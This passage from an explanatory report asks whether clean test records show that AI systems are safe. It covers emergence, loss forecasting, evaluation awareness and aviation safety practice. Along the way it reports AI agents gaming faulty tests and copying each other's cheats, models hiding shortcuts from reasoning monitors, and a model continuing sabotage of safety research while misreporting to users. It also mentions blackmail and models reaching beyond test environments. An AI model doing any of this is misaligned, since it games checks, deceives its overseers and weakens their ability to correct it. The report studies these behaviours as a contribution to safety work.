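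The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, and that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of the environments that Anthropic runs with its own tools. That review found no model that had broken out and reached forbidden outside systems, but it did find several configuration errors in these environments that models had used, none of which led to harm outside them. Anthropic has since added an automatic check that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. If the check works, a few months without an alert will be better evidence of containment than the months between April and July, when nobody was checking.

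## Whether emergent effects can be foreseen from smaller systems and single agents

Even a test that closely resembles today's use examines only today's model, usually working alone. Developers also want to make claims about successors trained with far more computing power and about large groups of agents that build on one another's work. Until those systems exist, the evidence has to come from smaller models and single agents, and it helps only if people can use it to predict how the larger systems will behave.

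### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed dozens of abilities that appear only in larger models. Typically, the models in a family did no better than guessing as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, and then their scores rose sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

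One of their examples shows that a model's failure can be a poor guide to what later models will do. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and was trained with about eight times as much computation, scored above chance. An assurance that later models of similar design would also fail, based on GPT-3's result, would therefore have been false.

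The model size at which an ability appears can also fall. In one study, training models to follow written instructions helped only those with about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. Evidence that small models lack an ability can therefore become outdated even if nobody builds a larger model.

### The reply about measurement

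*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and usually falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss on each token is L, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−L). A test that gives credit only if n tokens in a row are right then has an expected score of about e^(−nL), assuming errors on different tokens are independent.

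Steady gains in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in the accuracy of complete answers, as Ng argued. The table gives the figures for ten-token answers, and its last column shows how often a test with 100 such questions would record no successes.

| Chance of getting each token right | Score if all ten must be right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of no success in 100 questions |
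|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 | 91% |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 | 55% |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 | Almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | Almost 0 |

A model in the first row would probably show no sign of a dangerous ability when tested for it, even though it already gets half the tokens right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other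 gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores had not yet risen, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would rise. They also pointed out that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where the need to match a long answer exactly cannot be the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that grading only the model's top choice is also all-or-nothing. When they used a score that gives credit for the probability placed on the correct option, the jumps they examined in LaMDA disappeared.

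That settles the arithmetic examples fairly well, but not every case. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous scores smooth some jumps but not others. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups instead of spreading around an average.

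### When a smooth curve gives a warning

Schaeffer concluded in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". This follows only if someone is measuring the quantity that changes smoothly and knows the level at which harm begins.

Partial progress at addition is easy to measure, because the tester has the correct answer and can count the wrong digits. Progress towards an ability that nobody has thought of is much harder to measure, because nobody has written questions for it. Schaeffer and colleagues usually started from an ability that somebody had already noticed in a large model, then looked for early signs of it in smaller ones. A developer making a safety claim has to find those signs before the large model exists.

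The level of ability at which a model becomes harmful depends partly on how people use it. In the earlier example of a harmful plan with ten independent steps, if a developer considers a 50% chance of completing the plan unacceptable, the model reaches that limit when it gets each step right 93% of the time. But if an attacker can make ten separate attempts and needs only one to succeed, the model reaches it at about 76%. A developer that tracked the success rate per step but set its threshold at 93% would be warned too late.

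### Forecasting from loss

Researchers can now often predict a larger model's benchmark scores from smaller models trained in the same way. Multiple-choice scores are still harder to predict, because they depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. The more general approach is to track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before developers train it to act as an assistant.

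OpenAI published its own record of this loss in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate, but takes less than eight months at the new one. A forecaster who had extended the 2022–2025 trend would have expected to have years to prepare for models that arrived within months.

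The cause of the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, and informed outsiders could have understood the acceleration. A catch-up would still have surprised anyone who relied only on the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

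Loss also fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A developer watching only pretraining loss would have thought little was happening while models learned to reason at length and work as agents.

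By contrast, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from December on why OpenAI's loss data break from their earlier trend while two indices of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. If so, the same improvement in loss could raise one model's capability more than another's.

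An average over all text can also hide a large change in a rare skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test data depends on some dangerous knowledge, and a new model's loss on those tokens is 2 lower than the previous model's, so it is about seven times as likely to predict each one correctly. Its overall loss falls by only 0.00002 as a result, about a thousandth of the annual improvement before 2026.

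Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, then, a developer would still need to know the level at which harm begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a way to act without that knowledge. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which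 has its own alignment problems.

### Effects that exist only between agents

Even a good forecast of what one model will do may not be enough to predict what many copies of it will do together. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a useful account of such effects in 1997. He called a property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and the starting conditions, but people can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. Anyone who runs the same simulation still gets the same result.

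Bedau's main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives with two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life with exactly three. One starting pattern of five live cells grows and shifts for 1,103 steps before it settles into a set of stable, blinking and steadily moving shapes with a total of 116 live cells. Someone who knew the rules and had watched single cells for years would still have to run the pattern to find this out.

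If harm from a group of AI agents is weakly emergent, testers have to run the group to foresee it, and even a large collection of tests on single agents is no substitute. They can run the group in a simulation, and after many runs they may find regularities that let them predict the next run.

Until recently there was little evidence on how groups of language-model agents behave. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors can spread between agents and that agents built on the same model may fail together, and it mentions researchers' concerns about collusion. But it found that evidence of these failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and that it was unclear how far older research on multi-agent software applied to language-model agents.

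### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Vaid fixed each experiment's design, predictions and analysis in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the required wrong answer.

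Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents often wrote that they copied the cheat because it had been accepted before. The record also gave them a method that worked, which may be why even rejected cheats spread.

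Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

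#### What a clean record would have implied

In Vaid's results, none of 155 agents in teams of seven cheated when the shared record was empty, which is the kind of result a developer might rely on. By the rule of three, the rate of cheating under those conditions is below about 2%. A developer who applied that ceiling to the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted in each network would have expected at most about four cheats per round. There were about 57 in the networks where cheating reached 30%.

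More single-agent tests would not have closed this gap. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 agents alone, sees no cheating, and concludes that at most 1 in 1,000 will cheat. It then deploys 1,000 teams of 16, whose members share their accepted work. If the developer is right, there will be at most about 16 cheats in the first round, nearly all in different teams. But if there are 16, the automatic check accepts them, and teammates copy them at the rate Vaid found, the second round will bring about 225 more. The 3,000 tests measured how often an agent starts cheating, but they gave no evidence about how often it copies cheating, because agents running alone had no teammates to copy.

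The developer could still have foreseen much of this without running a network. In many of Vaid's experiments, a single live agent read a record that Vaid had prepared, and its response revealed the tendency to copy. This kind of test needs only one agent, provided it can see other agents' work. But it cannot easily show how far cheating will spread, which depends on who can see whose work and when somebody objects. For example, a warning from an honest agent greatly reduced cheating if it came before the system had accepted a cheat, but when the same warning came afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated. These group effects are closer to what Bedau meant by emergence.

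### How far the experiments generalise

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The main cause of first-round cheating without an example to copy was a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given the sentence. An agent could reasonably read the sentence, or an accepted cheat, as a sign of what its employer really wanted. That makes the result less sinister, although the instructions still forbade the cheat.

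The effect also varied between models and problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a good result for a model in one setting may not hold in another. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even with a planted cheater among them. A developer who tested only that problem would have found no cheating in a full network of 256 agents, so running the whole group does not guarantee that the effect will show up either.

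The habit also did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore limit the spread of cheating, though Vaid did not test what happens when cheats enter a permanent shared memory or a training set.

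Reports from less artificial settings suggest that the basic effect is real. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

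The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much of the misconduct in the 2026 incidents came from imitation. In one incident, agents shared exploits on a message board, and the behaviour seems to have spread through the group. But an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board made existing misbehaviour worse, and careful tests of single agents might have revealed the problem before the agents interacted.

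## Whether models act differently when they are tested

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can recognise and mention a test without changing its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour directly undermines the inference from a clean record. If the model would have done the same thing in real use, the test still gives an accurate picture of its behaviour. Recognition matters because a model must suspect a test before it can change its behaviour in response, and the model's own remarks are often the only sign of recognition that testers can see.

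### Whether models can recognise a test

Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to forecast how OpenAI's models would misbehave, and also measured how recognisable tests are. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real ChatGPT use, from simulated use built on real conversations, and from six groups of traditional tests. They gave each one to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the transcript came from a test. Separate monitors searched the model's original reasoning for statements that this was an evaluation and for reasoning about the oversight process.

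| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning says it is an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

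Reward hacking means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The table leaves out two other groups of ability tests, in which the copy classed 98.9% and 99.5% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

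These figures show what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked about a complete transcript. It may never have considered the question while doing the task, so the figures don't show what it believed at the time.

Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The probe also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that they already look artificial to the model.

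Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tried this on six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model, at the layer where the probe worked best, it ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and near-perfect scores for GPT-5.2. Two of the models already distinguished the two kinds of prompt before their developers trained them to act as assistants, so a model evidently doesn't need to be taught about tests to tell them apart from ordinary conversation.

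### Whether models say so

How often models mention testing varies widely. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. The six models in their own study mentioned it in only 0.2% to 6.1% of answers to an honesty test, even by a generous count.

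A low figure is not very reassuring, because a model's remarks are a poor guide to its internal state. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score for each prompt with what the model wrote. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the network's activity correlated with the model's writing at least as well as the probe did.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether behaviour can depend on a test that the model never mentions. They used coding models trained to write more type hints in tests than in real use. Type hints are notes in a program about what kind of data it handles, and they are a convenient marker because they are harmless. The researchers regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of testing. One model still used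 type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that models can act differently in tests without mentioning them, but not that this is common. The 2026 overview reports one natural example, in which Claude Mythos acted as though it recognised a test but showed no sign of this in its reasoning.

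Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from its products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

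Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved. If shortcuts grew as much as the signs of them did, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same figures show that reading the reasoning remained useful. Even at the end, the model mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts, compared with 89% at the start. For a monitor that never missed a mention, this drop in sensitivity would raise the ceiling that a clean record puts on the rate of the behaviour by only about 40%. But nobody can assume similar sensitivity for conduct that a model has more reason to hide. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several laboratories, recommended investing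 in such monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it might be fragile. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Even a falling rate of stated awareness is ambiguous. On another of OpenAI's measures, GPT-5.2 showed evaluation awareness in about 10 of every 100,000 real ChatGPT replies, and GPT-5.4 in about 2. Evaluation awareness may be less common in the newer model, or the model may put it in writing less often.

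### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The simplest approach is to compare answers that mention a test with answers that don't. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, a LessWrong post, summarises a study of this kind by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. About 3% to 6% of the models' answers to safety tests mentioned that they might be being tested, and the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the others.

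According to the post, blatantly harmful requests are more likely both to make a model suspect a test and to make it refuse, so some of this gap may have nothing to do with awareness. The researchers therefore compared repeated answers to the same request. With this method, the effect of awareness varied a great deal over training, though it seemed to grow during reinforcement learning.

Even taken at face value, the gap also has little effect on the overall results. If 6% of answers mention a test, and models refuse 18 points more often in those answers because of it, the overall refusal rate is about one point too high. Stated awareness alone could hardly make a dangerous model look safe. Unstated awareness could distort the results more, and a comparison based on what models say would miss it.

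Researchers can avoid the problem by changing whether the model believes it is being tested, while leaving the task alone. One method is steering, which adds or removes a pattern in the model's internal activity while it works. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by a speaker from Apollo Research, describes such an experiment from Anthropic's safety document for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more, which made it look more like its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Some of the newer model's apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests. Alternatively, the pattern may help the model notice anything suspicious, including a harmful request, in which case suppressing it would cause misbehaviour in real use too.

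Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports on experiments that steered several open models towards and away from this awareness. Without steering, Qwen3 carried out 20% of harmful tasks in realistic settings. Steered away from awareness, it carried out 42%, so an ordinary test would have understated the risk by about half. QwQ showed the opposite pattern, carrying out 36% of the tasks without steering, 56% when steered towards awareness and 29% when steered away. A model may complete a harmful task because its reasoning treats the task as an exercise with no real consequences.

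*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a draft by an independent researcher, reports that telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers were about to review its response made it 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests. The same message made the open model qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the requests used for this comparison. The message also suggests that the request has a legitimate purpose, so it may have changed more than the models' belief about being tested.

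Telling a model that it is deployed may not be enough to stop it from acting as it does in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show a marker behaviour in tests. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also evaluate deployed systems.

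In other cases, awareness makes no visible difference. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open model Kimi K2.5 used blackmail about equally often whether or not it said it suspected a test. Heidari and colleagues fairly describe the evidence on behaviour as mixed. Awareness clearly can change what a model does, but the size and even the direction of the change differ between models, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every test score.

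### Why a model might behave differently

A model could recognise tests and act differently in them without planning to seize power. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) shows how ordinary training could teach an agent to follow rules only in some situations. Suppose an agent is rewarded for completing its task and penalised if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule gains 10 points, the penalty is 50 and the monitor catches one violation in ten, a violation earns 5 points on average, so training will favour it. The developer may then add separate alignment training that rewards following the rules. An agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in alignment training and break them in task training. Baum's argument is an analysis of incentives, so it doesn't show how often this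 happens.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives a less menacing explanation, that models act as they think researchers expect. When the researchers steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, its evaluation awareness rose about as much as when they steered it towards scheming. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at noticing signs of a test.

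The reason a model acts differently when tested affects whether the test understates or exaggerates the danger. If a model behaves well only where it expects a penalty, a clean record makes it look safer than it is. A model that plays along with its audience might also misbehave because the scenario seems to call for it, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Summerfield and colleagues suspected this of many scheming experiments. In both cases, the test results would not apply directly to real use.

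### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage test

AI companies increasingly use their models to help with safety research, and a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. In 2026 UK AISI tested for this in pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and in the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which the model worked as a research agent inside an AI company and completed a whole task without human help. The scenarios varied in the method and motivation of the research, and in whether it threatened the model's continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers checked the transcripts.

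None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but the reviewers found that these were grading errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused the work, so refusals do not explain their clean records.

The institute then gave the models work in which sabotage was already under way. Another model had written the earlier reasoning and actions, and the tested model could expose the sabotage or continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, what it told users differed from its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the institute does not know why.

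The paper does not conclude that the models would never sabotage real research. When asked, all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use, so it cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. It also notes that the scenarios cover only a limited range of situations. By the rule of three, one run of each scenario without sabotage would put the rate of sabotage below about 1%, and only for tasks like those in the test.

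Awareness of being tested weakens the result more when a model acts on it more consistently. Suppose a dangerous model would sabotage 5% of such tasks, except where it recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. The table shows how much 297 clean scenarios should then change the estimate of an assessor who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous.

| Share of scenarios in which the model recognises the test and so behaves well | Chance that a dangerous model passes all 297 | Probability that the model is dangerous, after a pass |
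|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 4 million | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 23% | 5% |
| 99% | 86% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

A model that recognised half of the scenarios would still almost certainly fail. The record loses its value only when the model recognises nearly all of them, as the strategic assistant does in Kovařík and colleagues' game-theoretic model. The calculation assumes that the model recognises each scenario independently of the others. If all the scenarios share a clue, the model will tend to recognise all or none of them.

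A model's row depends on how often it notices a test on its own and behaves better as a result. Nobody knows this for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, and the institute's finding that models can identify its scenarios when asked does not settle it. The 7% figure suggests that being able to recognise a test does not always lead to good behaviour, since Mythos Preview continued sabotage in tests run by the same institute. But continuing sabotage that someone else began may differ from starting it, and the institute says the relationship is unclear.

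The institute also tries to measure how often models say, unprompted, that they suspect a test. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that the AI evaluator running a conversation can rewind it and try a different turn, and often does so when the tested model refuses or shows that it suspects a test. Rewinding may produce a more convincing scenario, or a conversation in which the model still suspects a test but doesn't say so.

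### More realistic tests

OpenAI's simulated conversations are close to a test that a model can't distinguish from real use. A model that misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real, and whose judgement was as good as the GPT-5.2 copy's, would mistake about 1 in 10,000 scheming tests for real use. It would therefore have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without misbehaving. But it would mistake 95% of the simulated conversations for real use, so testers would see it misbehave almost immediately.

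Traditional tests can also be made harder to recognise. The Olmo study found that models mentioned testing least often on Fortress, a set of harmful requests with more realistic and detailed context than the others. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic scenario around it. Adding a realistic company and emails may therefore not help much if nobody would give an AI the task.

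Testers could also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use type hints only in tests. Steering made it behave during a test as it would have in real use. This is promising, but the researchers knew how the model would behave in real use because they had trained it to behave that way. If a tester steers an ordinary model and sees no misbehaviour, they can't be sure that the steering worked. Heidari and colleagues also found that strong steering could damage a model's answers, so any misbehaviour that appears may be a side effect of the steering.

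Ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to sabotage safety research or take control of a company's servers, so simulated use does little to test whether it would. Testers have to invent such a chance, and the model may recognise the invented situation as a test.

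## How other industries treat failures they have never seen

Other industries had to make decisions about failures that testing could not reveal before AI developers did. Regulators cannot deliberately cause enough airliner crashes or reactor meltdowns to measure directly how often they happen, so they need other grounds for confidence when approving these systems. Their methods differ considerably, and every industry described here has had a serious, unexpected failure after a long period without trouble.

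### The one-in-a-billion rule

American rules require that any system failure likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes this to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to rough estimates that British regulators made when certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in ten million per flight hour for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion.

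No manufacturer flies an aircraft for a billion hours to check this, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. Engineers instead combine the rates of failures they can measure. Suppose a part fails once in a million hours, and its backup is already broken one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft loses both about once in a billion hours. The FAA does not accept this arithmetic alone. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and a low enough calculated rate is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

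An aircraft with a broken backup flies normally until the main part also fails, so a clean record can be misleading. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that its existing rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which one undetected failure, combined with another, could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. One accepted way is to keep the chance that the backup is broken at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need checking every 100 hours.

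### The Boeing 787's batteries

Boeing's 787 passed through this system with a badly wrong estimate of how often its battery cells would fail. Boeing expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with permanently installed lithium-ion batteries, so there was no airline record to consult. The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, turned to about 14,000 similar cells it had sold for industrial use, none of which had failed. Boeing used this information to estimate that a cell would vent smoke or gas about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

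In January 2013 two batteries vented within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that many flight hours would have been about 1 in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 flight hours, which is at least 120 times the rate Boeing had estimated.

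Even if the industrial record was accurate, GS Yuasa's analysis did not examine whether the industrial cells had worked under conditions like those in an aircraft. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a pre-production battery, and that cell smoked but its neighbours did not. Boeing concluded from this one experiment that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread. In the first of the 2013 incidents, on an aircraft parked in Boston, a failure in one cell spread to the other seven. The NTSB found that the test battery differed from the final design and that GS Yuasa had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service.

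Among other changes, Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. This remedy did not depend on a better estimate, because the enclosure helps protect the passengers whatever makes a cell overheat. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA also asks manufacturers to justify the assumptions and data behind any claim that a failure is extremely improbable, as the NTSB had recommended.

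### Good practice instead of a failure rate

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex software may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system could enter. It allows manufacturers to use "development assurance" instead, which means defining the system's requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. Bishop and colleagues point out that Western regulators therefore do not ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, explicitly does not assign a failure rate to software that complies with it.

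Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think this approach is right. They report that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had crashed beyond repair because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. They distrust failure rates based on past use. A program that mishandles 29 February, for example, could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and fail on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that any copy will run for two hours.

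The leap-year example shows that a sample can leave out the days that matter, which is a problem with the sample rather than with statistics. Daniels and Tudor themselves rely on a clean record when they argue that the standard works. But decades of software meeting its requirements are not evidence that the requirements were safe, and Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software met its requirements, which made it push the nose down after a sensor failed.

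### Twin-engine flights far from land

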